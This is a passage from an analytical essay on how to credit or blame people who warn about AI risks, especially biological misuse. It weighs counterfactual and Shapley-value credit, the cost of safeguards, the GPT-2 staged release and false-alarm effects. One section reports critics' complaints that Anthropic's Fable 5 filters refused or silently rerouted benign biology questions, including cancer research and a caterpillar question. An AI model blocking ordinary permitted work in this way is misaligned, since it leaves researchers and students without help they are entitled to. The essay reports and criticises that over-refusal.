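| Safeguards were coming anyway | 0.85 points | 88% to 90% | 0.017 points | at least 17 |
| AI helps novices less | 0.3 points | 60% to 90% | 0.09 points | at least 90 |
| The model can't help an attacker | 0 | 60% to 90% | 0 | 0 |

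The chance that the safeguard would have been adopted without the warning is the hardest number to estimate, because it concerns a situation that didn't happen. It is also easy to abuse, since an admirer can say that nobody would have acted without the warning and a critic can say that everyone was about to act. A scorer should give a range and the evidence for each end.

A warning often speeds up a safeguard that would have come eventually. If a law that cuts the yearly risk by 0.85 points takes effect two years early because of a warning, the warning gets credit for removing about 1.7 points of risk in total, and no credit for later years.

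### When two warners would each have been enough

Jason Matheny had testified about the same danger four months before Amodei's warning. When several people give a warning, one way to judge each person's credit is to ask whether the safeguard would have existed without them. This test works badly when more than one of them would have been enough alone.

Suppose two engineers persuade a town council to build a flood barrier that cuts the risk of a flood from 50% to 10%. Either engineer alone would have persuaded the council. The barrier would have been built without the first engineer, so she gets no credit for the 40-percentage-point drop in risk. The second gets none for the same reason.

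Courts have faced the same problem when assigning responsibility for harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine had merged with another fire before it burned a man's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could not escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have done the damage anyway. Building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed a general test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. The first engineer's warning and a council willing to listen form such a set, because they are enough together but not without her warning. Her warning is therefore a cause, and so is her colleague's by the same reasoning.

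Wright's test identifies the contributors but doesn't measure their shares. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, does. Each contributor's share is the average difference they make when contributors are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever of the two engineers is added first contributes all 40 points and the other contributes none, so each gets an average of 20 points.

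If the council would have acted only after hearing both engineers, there would have been no barrier had either stayed silent. The "without whom" test then gives each of them the full 40 points, totaling 80, twice the risk they removed. The Shapley value again gives them 20 each.

The method also works when one warning has more effect than another. Suppose the safeguards in the experts' scenario had a 60% chance with no warning, 85% with only a famous chief executive's warning, 80% with only a biologist's, and 90% with both.

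| | "Without whom" test | Shapley value | Expected deaths avoided a year (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 10 points | 17.5 points | at least 149 |
| Biologist | 5 points | 12.5 points | at least 106 |
| Total, out of a 30-point rise | 15 points | 30 points | at least 255 |

The chief executive adds 25 points if he speaks first and 10 if he speaks second, for an average of 17.5. The "without whom" test leaves half the rise unassigned.

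One weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on whom the scorer counts as a contributor. The council could have refused to build the barrier, so it has a claim to a share. Including it gives the council two-thirds of the credit and cuts each engineer's share from 20 points to about 7. Another weakness is that averaging over every order ignores the order in which people actually spoke. If the council voted before the second engineer spoke, she didn't influence the vote, and a formula that gave her half the credit would be wrong. The dates of decisions also matter for Matheny and Amodei, because Matheny spoke first.

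Equal shares can also lead people to make bad choices. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined four people whose combined weight is just enough to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person is ready to take any empty place. One of the four could leave and save ten other people on her own. If she counts her share as 25 miners, she will stay, although leaving would save ten more lives. Someone deciding whether to give one more warning about AI should therefore ask what it would add to those people have already heard. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing praise afterwards.

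### Warners who build what they warn about

Anthropic trains models that it says could help people make biological weapons, builds the filters that block this help, and employs the man who gave the warning. People disagree about whether anyone deserves credit for preventing a risk they helped create.

One view is that a developer should get at best a score of zero for safeguards that stop its own AI from causing harm, because it owes those safeguards to the public. Similarly, a factory that puts a filter on its own chimney hasn't done its neighbours a favour, because they would have had clean air if nobody had built the factory. Giving developers credit would also reward them for creating dangers that they can then be praised for controlling.

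The other answer is to judge a developer against what other companies would have done. If a less careful rival would have built the same capability a few months later, a careful developer may leave people safer than they would have been without it. It may also develop filters that rivals copy. If careful developers get no credit for this, they have less reason to be careful or to warn anyone.

A company's safeguards can reduce risk even if the company has increased it overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 1.0% with the company's model unprotected and 0.6% with its safeguards on. The safeguards cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If nobody else would have built such a model and the risk would otherwise have been 0.3%, the company has still doubled the risk. If a careless rival would have built one and the risk would have been 0.8%, the company has lowered it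 by 0.2 points.

Some evidence suggests that others would have built the capability anyway. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as dangerous in biology two months after Anthropic activated its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. But OpenAI might have moved more slowly without competition from Anthropic, so we can't tell from the release dates alone.

Anthropic is also extending what its models can do in biology. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by Business Standard, describes the company's laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. One unnamed source said Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention. The company says human oversight remains essential. Such work might speed up the search for medicines, but it could also weaken the skill barrier that may be keeping attackers out.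 The same report says Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, so it has much to gain from both the capability and a reputation for safety.

A scorer can avoid some of the argument by scoring each act separately. Anthropic would have existed whether or not Amodei testified that day, so the scorer can take the company's existence as given when assigning influence credit for the testimony. An ordinary citizen who had given the same testimony with the same effect would earn the same credit. The score for Anthropic's decision to build the models depends on what rivals would have done. The scorer should not use the credit for the testimony to settle whether Anthropic has made the world safer overall.

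Amodei writes that it is his "duty as an AI leader" to be open about the risks. If so, he might deserve less praise for warning people than someone who had no such duty, but the duty would not change how many deaths the warning prevented.

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that sent most biology questions to a weaker model. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quoted a company representative acknowledging that the filters might block "some benign requests". Researchers objected at once, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that they were especially angry that some of the switches would happen without the user's knowledge, a plan Anthropic then dropped. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic scientist, complained that the model wouldn't help people using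 AI to study cancer.

An anonymous biologist in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* wrote that the filters stopped people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework. The biologist feared that Anthropic's warnings would lead governments to impose similar limits on every new model, which would slow the search for treatments. The post appeared while Fable 5 was offline because of a US export-control order. After the model returned in July, NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected more complaints. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which the model seemed to refuse a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research.

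Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) confirmed that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It reported that, in the company's tests, a revised filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Most of the improvement was for everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. The filter still caught virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

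So the average figures understate the burden on the people most affected. According to pharmaphorum, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases itself. Nearly all of a virologist's questions could fall in the remaining 5%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists access to a stronger model's advanced biology capabilities, but enrolment had not yet opened.

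Blocked users lost less than they would have from a complete refusal, since they could usually still get an answer from the weaker model. But the difference between the two models could be large in drug design, where Anthropic claimed that the new model had sped up parts of the work about tenfold.

Delay is another drawback. Anthropic says that without the broad filter, it would have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the filters. The company defends the broad filter by comparing it with that delay, since most users got access earlier. Its critics compare it with a release under narrower filters, which would have restricted biologists less.

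Some safety work is wasted effort. Amodei writes that when Anthropic follows a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily end up "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts". The number is probably a figure of speech, but it comes from someone who generally favours safety rules.

A scorer has to subtract these harms before multiplying by the warning's effect, because a warner who shares credit for a safeguard also shares responsibility for the harm it does. In the experts' scenario, the safeguards avoid at least 850 expected deaths a year. Suppose they also cause a one-month delay to a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, so that about 833 more people die. The safeguards' net benefit that year is then 17 lives, and a warner who raised the chance of their adoption by 30 percentage points is credited with saving about five lives instead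 of 255.

The one-month delay is invented, and nobody has shown that Fable 5's filters delayed any treatment. But an accurate count of any harm the filters caused could change the verdict as much as an accurate count of attacks.

Warnings can also do harm directly. In a 1999 memo found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Any extra risk of this kind also reduces the warner's credit, even if the safeguards work perfectly.

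### False alarms and lost trust

If a warning turns out to be false, people may ignore the next one. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf effect" most closely with tornadoes, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms and the weather service records which ones, but their findings conflict.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical gap between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer notice. They concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives simply by issuing more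 warnings to catch more tornadoes, or fewer to avoid false alarms.

Ten years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took protective action. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

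Trainor and his co-authors (2015) surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, but it did predict whether they took protective action. Respondents also disagreed about what counted as a false alarm, and some included tornadoes that struck but missed their own property.

Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they had done, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are harder to misremember but have many other causes. The southeastern counties in the survey may also have been too alike to reveal an effect. On average, 87% to 88% of their warnings were false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning was false. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms probably lead to some deaths but don't make most people ignore warnings.

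Staying silent can also reduce trust. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service.

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the loss of trust worse. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, so people can put up with many false alarms. Blocking biology research for months is a much greater burden. A tornado warning also expires the same day, when anyone can check whether a tornado came. A biological attack would be rare even if the warning were right, so a few years without one are only weak evidence against it, but the public may still treat them as a false alarm and lose trust in the warner.

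The loss can be measured in the same units as the credit. Suppose one failed warning lowers the chance that governments adopt the experts' safeguards after the next, well-founded warning from 90% to 80%. That adds 0.85 × 0.10, or 0.085 percentage points, to yearly risk, a third of the 0.255 points in the first example. The next warner may be a different person with better evidence, so the loss should count against whoever gave the failed warning. This applies only if the warning failed on its own terms, for example because its date passed and tests showed that the capability hadn't arrived.

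## Why critics and proponents score the same events differently

Critics and defenders of AI warnings both cite GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019. Critics call the warning a false alarm, while defenders say OpenAI was right about what machine-written text would do and only a few years early. The two sides score the warning differently even though they agree on most of what happened.

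### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, on February 14, 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing emails. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version. Dario Amodei was one of the post's seven authors, so GPT-2 is part of his record too.

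The announcement was less confident than it is reputed to be. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that other researchers could copy the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It gave no probability or date for the misuses.

Many researchers scorned OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it fearmongering and a publicity stunt. Howard (2019) summed up the academic complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*: the model was nothing special, and OpenAI was hiding it to get attention. Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point because he was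 sure that people would use the technology maliciously.

He still couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release the model. Withholding it would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. But he estimated that copying it would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay and a small group working on defences could not. The online magazine The Gradient published articles on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for release, and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding it.

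In May 2019 OpenAI switched to a policy it called staged release, MIT Technology Review reported. It published larger versions one at a time and let outside researchers study the full model.

| Date (2019) | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Four feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | Similar models were already within many groups' reach |
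| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The August report gave reasons for concern. In one survey by Cornell researchers, 72% of readers found GPT-2 news articles credible, after a person had picked out the better samples, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Software for detecting machine-written text was right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more.

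In November, OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had found only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, and no actual cases. It cautioned that it couldn't know about every threat.

That finding is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. OpenAI published it on the day it released the full model, so it covers only the nine months when the public had smaller versions. The following years were a better test because anyone could download the full GPT-2. If OpenAI's caution had been the only thing preventing a surge in fake news, the surge should have come then, but it didn't, at least not with GPT-2.

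### Clark's reassessment

Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the post, had since co-founded Anthropic. Five years after the announcement, Clark (2024) reviewed in *Import AI 375* what he and his colleagues had written and found that all of it had happened, "but it mostly happened with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also thought the effects had so far been less serious than they had expected.

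Clark explains some of the errors. The team had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, but few groups were as skilled as OpenAI. Misuse became common only after companies built chatbots that anyone could operate. In his view, the most disruptive use was churning out low-grade text to make money, which nobody had listed.

Clark suspects that the slow release of GPT-2 also backfired, because other groups hurried to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. The slow release couldn't have worked for long anyway, because training became much cheaper. Clark doubled a public estimate of GPT-2's training cost to get $100,000, and calculated that the same training would cost about $500 by 2024.

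| Part of the 2019 warning | What Clark found in 2024 | Who tends to cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of misuse | All four had happened | Defenders |
| The model responsible | Mostly systems much better than GPT-2 | Critics |
| Timing | Much later than the team expected | Critics, as an error; defenders, as a small one |
| Severity | Less than the team expected | Critics |
| Most disruptive use | Not on the list | Critics |

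On this evidence, OpenAI deserves credit for accurately predicting the kinds of misuse, but little for predicting their timing or scale. The 2019 post gave no date, so the timing error would be hard to establish from the post alone. The evidence for it is Clark's recollection that the team saw these dangers as "imminent and significant". Few people who issue warnings volunteer this kind of information, and a scorer who had only the published text might have given OpenAI a higher score than it deserved.

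### The argument in 2026

In November 2026 the political writer Richard Hanania distinguished the AI industry's prediction that AI would improve very quickly from its prediction that AI would transform the world. He thinks those who made the first prediction "have clearly been correct". On the second, he asks where the economic growth and job losses are, and how much longer people will have to wait for them. He finds the failure of the second prediction more puzzling because the first came true.

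Hanania's question is a good test of forecasts about the whole economy, because governments publish growth and employment figures every few months. It is much less useful for judging Amodei's biological warning, because an attack that was unlikely in any given year would not show up in those figures until it happened.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already offered a solution to Hanania's puzzle in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. People and organisations adopt products only as fast as they change their habits. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. On this view, AI can improve very fast while its effects arrive slowly.

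This applies only partly to misuse. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to approve software or retrain staff, but he still has to do the laboratory work, which a better chatbot doesn't do for him. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the best defences often lie outside the model. A request to a chatbot for a polite email doesn't show whether the user will send it to a customer or a fraud victim, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. In biology, the same reasoning would favour screening DNA orders over training models to refuse questions.

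In the autumn, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) instead replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

Pinker's main argument is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also thinks the doom scenarios confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

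Alexander answered on October 6, 2026, with a list of Pinker's earlier doubts. In 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker pointed to another simple failure and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." The next models solved these problems and much harder ones. Alexander concludes that people should expect each generation to beat the last, since nobody has a good argument for where improvement will stop.

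He also disputes Pinker's account of intelligence. He cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. The argument that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare reminds him of a 2017 joke paper that used the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. A cruise ship is larger than a person, even though "large" can mean tall, wide or heavy.

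Alexander has the better record on capability, as Pinker has largely conceded. But that record can't settle the argument about harm. Even Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20%, so he expects people to survive systems far more capable than today's. And the 2025 laboratory trial suggests that Pinker's point about observation and experiment is fairly strong in biology.

### What the sceptics concede about biology

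In January 2026 Amodei answered his sceptics in *The Adolescence of Technology*. One objection was that everything dangerous is already on the internet. He repeated his 2023 point that the hard parts aren't, and added that a model can guide someone through a long process step by step. Another was that attacks are rare because few people want to commit them. Amodei argued that most people with the skill to make such weapons don't want to use them, and that AI could give the skill to people who do. He thought models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. The 2025 laboratory trial is evidence against gains that large for novices, at least with that year's models.

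Critics of AI doom take biological risks more seriously than their headlines suggest. In October 2026 an essay in Prospect attacked the whole "existential risk" story but listed help with bioweapons among the things AI might do for malign people, adding that this "could be hard to implement in practice". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, but argues that the danger is just as real without AI. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, considers extinction by AI about as likely as an alien landing. Yet he told the interviewer Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that biological warfare is a real existential risk. Pinker also takes bioterrorism seriously.

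None of them has endorsed Amodei's dates or his account of what the models could do. But a reader who divides people into "doomers" and "sceptics" and assumes that all sceptics reject the 2023 warning will misjudge several of them. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) separates AI safety from AI doom for much the same reason.

Much of the public disagreement comes from people scoring different claims. Hanania scores the predicted upheaval, Alexander scores the improvement in AI, and most of Pinker's arguments concern extinction, so all three could be right at once.

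### Different starting beliefs

People who agree on what the claim is may still start with very different beliefs about how likely it is. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a reason to start with a low probability. For as long as anyone alive can remember, people have predicted that technology was about to destroy civilisation through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming, and civilisation is still here.

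This is a fair reason for caution, but it has limits. Palladium says that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning. Some of the dangers may have shrunk because people acted on the warnings, as they did with the ozone layer. Predictions of extinction have a further problem. Nobody would be left to record a correct one, so every surviving civilisation has a history without extinction, whatever the risk was. This problem doesn't apply to a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, because billions would survive to record it. The lack of such attacks in the past is therefore evidence that they are rare.

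Others start with a higher probability of catastrophe because of what AI researchers believe. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes a survey published in 2024 in which the median researcher gave extinction or something similarly bad a probability of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. The average was between 15% and 20% because a minority gave very high probabilities. The survey is old by the standards of AI, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting what society will do with it.

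Suppose one person is 80% confident that AI has raised the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and another is only 10% confident. Three years pass without an epidemic. As calculated earlier, the likelihood ratio for that outcome is about 0.96.

Each person updates by converting their belief to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting back. A belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.964 gives about 3.86 to 1, which is 79%. The other person's belief goes from 10% to 9.7%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they are still about 70 percentage points apart.

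A good experiment would provide stronger evidence. For example, a study might find nothing 90% of the time if the danger is unreal and 30% of the time if it is real. Finding nothing would then be three times as likely if the danger is unreal, so the likelihood ratio of real to unreal would be one-third. If the study found something, the ratio would be 70% divided by 10%, or 7.

| | Starts at 80% | Starts at 10% |
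|---|---|---|
| After three years without an epidemic | 79% | 9.7% |
| After one study that finds nothing | 57% | 3.6% |
| After three independent studies that find nothing | 13% | 0.4% |
| After one study that finds something | 97% | 44% |

After one negative study, the worried person, who started at 80%, should still think the danger more likely than not. The sceptic, who started at 10% and is now below 4%, may see this as stubbornness, but it follows from the worried person's higher starting estimate. After three such studies the worried person should be at 13%, and anyone still near 80% would need to explain why. Similarly, a sceptic who stayed at 10% after one positive study would be ignoring it.

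The table assumes that both people accept the same ratio, but in practice they often don't. A critic may treat the 2025 laboratory trial as strong evidence about AI in general, while a proponent may consider it barely relevant to 2026 models and use a ratio close to 1. This disagreement is easier to resolve than the first, because critics and proponents can discuss a study's design before anyone runs it.

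### Who has to prove what

By the 2025 trial's estimate, AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so someone who thinks the warner must prove the danger will conclude that the case has failed. But because the range also extends to 2.6, nobody has shown the models to be safe in the eyes of someone who thinks the developer must prove safety.

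Clark came to believe that people who warn of a danger should bear more of the burden of proof. One lesson he drew from GPT-2 was that "strong claims demand strong evidence." OpenAI had tested whether people believed machine-written news, which he thinks helped, but it asserted the danger of impersonation without running an experiment. He also worries that governments rarely give back powers they have taken, so a rule based on a mistaken forecast may last long after the mistake is obvious.

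Anthropic put the burden of proof on showing safety when it strengthened Claude Opus 4's protections because it couldn't clearly rule out the danger. That rule makes sense if waiting for proof of danger might mean waiting for an attack. But it can justify almost any restriction, because no test can show that a model will never help anyone do harm. Clark saw this difficulty too. He wrote that strong regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, and that he wasn't sure anyone had worked out what it would cost.

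People assign the burden of proof mostly according to which mistake they fear more. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* contrasts the investor Marc Andreessen with people shaped by the catastrophes of the twentieth century. Andreessen has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since it would delay cures. The others are more suspicious of grand visions of the future and more afraid of moving too fast. Persuasion is closer to Andreessen when it argues that an AI that could design a virus might also help design a vaccine against it.

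Suppose a restriction would prevent the harm if the danger is real and would be wasted if it isn't. Someone who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a wasted restriction should support the restriction whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, because at 10% the expected losses are equal (10% × 9 = 90% × 1). For someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If both put the probability at 30%, only the first will want the restriction, even though they agree about the facts.

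They may then score the warning differently. The first person may call it justified even if the danger turns out to be unreal, because acting at 30% was a good bet, while the second may call it alarmism. A scorer should keep these verdicts separate from credit for accuracy, which they don't measure. Judging whether a warning was justified should also include the harm that false alarms do to later warnings.

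### Interest and reputation

Prospect's October essay argues that the real answer to AI doom is to address the framing rather than the probabilities. Its author thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that boosters and doomers both advertise the technology's power. In the essay, the linguist Emily Bender complains about who gets treated as an expert. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract people from the power AI companies already have.

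This criticism affects how much weight a company's testimony deserves, but it can't show that the testimony is false. Suppose a company would announce a danger 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the announcement makes its product sound impressive. Its warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so someone who thought the danger was 10% likely should move to about 14%. If the company would make the announcement whether or not the danger were real, the ratio is 1 and the announcement is worthless as evidence.

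The charge of self-interest poorly fits some of the people who warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, and Jacob Coxon announced his fears while resigning from Anthropic. The essay allows that the warnings may be sincere, suggesting that the industry now believes its own myth. That may be true, but it is a different accusation, and showing that a sincere belief is mistaken requires evidence about the world.

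Critics have interests too. Some work for companies that would benefit from lighter rules. Others have a public record to protect, as does almost everyone named in this section. Pinker has been doubting AI's progress in print since about 2019, and Alexander has been predicting it for years. Each would be embarrassed to lose, especially in front of an audience that has picked a side. The results of a laboratory trial in which the judges didn't know who had used AI are better evidence than any of their opinions, partly because those judges couldn't have favoured a side.

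### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also studied what the experts said after a forecast failed. They rarely said they had been wrong. Some said that a condition of the forecast hadn't been met, or that something unforeseeable had interfered. Others said that the event had almost happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. Still others said they had made the right mistake, because underestimating the danger would have been worse.

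Experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union, for example, could say that the August 1991 coup had nearly succeeded.

Any of these defences may be true, but Tetlock saw evidence of bias in how unevenly experts used them. Experts who had been confident and wrong used them most, while those who had been right rarely said that they had almost been wrong. He had also asked some experts beforehand how likely various outcomes were if their own view was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. When the outcome went against them, they changed their minds less than their earlier answers required.

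People who warn about AI can use all of these defences. If no attack occurs, they can say that the guardrails held, so the warning's condition was never met. They can describe each banned account as an attack that almost happened. Defenders of the GPT-2 warning say it was "wrong only on timing", and many people would call an exaggerated warning about bioweapons the right mistake to make.

Proponents can most easily back away from a prediction of harm by replacing it with a claim about capability, which leaves the original prediction unscored. Someone who told friends in 2023 to expect a biological attack within three years can now cite a virology test and say that the important thing was what the models could do.

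Critics can also retreat, from saying that AI will not be able to do something to saying that it will not matter if it does. Someone who said in 2022 that language models would never master arithmetic can say in 2026 that mathematics isn't the kind of intelligence that changes the world. The new claim may be correct, but the earlier prediction should still be recorded beside it as a miss.

A fallback claim is a retreat if the person made it only after their first claim failed. Supporters who cite capability are retreating from Amodei's spoken summary, but not from his written testimony, which didn't predict an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor published their argument about slow adoption in 2025, well before Hanania complained that the effects were missing, so they can't have invented it to explain his observation. Hanania openly concedes that the capability forecasts were right. Pinker's case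 is mixed because he doubted that the models would improve much but has since admitted the error, which Tetlock's experts rarely did.

The defense that a warning was "wrong only on timing" is especially suspect when the timing was the reason to act. Clark applies this point to himself, comparing forecasting AI's risks to knowing that a market price is wrong but not when it will correct. Investors who are right about the price can still go bankrupt before it does. If a government restricts a technology this year because of a harm that arrives in ten years, with different models and different users, the restriction may have achieved nothing. For the same reason, a critic who says progress is about to stall should give a date and accept having been wrong if progress hasn't stalled by then.

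### What evidence can settle

A new laboratory trial and a review of blocked accounts, both described earlier, could settle much of the argument about biological misuse. Official statistics will settle Hanania's questions about growth and jobs, provided he and the people he criticises say what numbers they expect and by when. Pinker's doubts about where AI's abilities will level off are also testable, and the models' performance has already put some of them to the test.

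The yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is also a question of fact, but epidemics are too rare for anyone to measure it soon. For now, people have to rely on indirect evidence about each step of an attack, and their estimates will still depend heavily on their starting beliefs.

Two people who agree on how long treatments would be delayed and how often governments misuse power over technology could still want different laws. They may disagree about how many delayed treatments are worth accepting to reduce the chance of a disaster, whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or how much power a government should hold over a technology it may be wrong about. The facts are relevant to all three questions, but experiments cannot settle them.

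People who disagree about how dangerous AI is already support more independent measurement of it. In its 2019 GPT-2 post, OpenAI asked governments to track what AI systems could do and how people used them, and this is the part of the post that Clark remained confident about in 2024. Pinker wants independent oversight, and Persuasion's sceptic wants outside experts to monitor and test the most powerful models.
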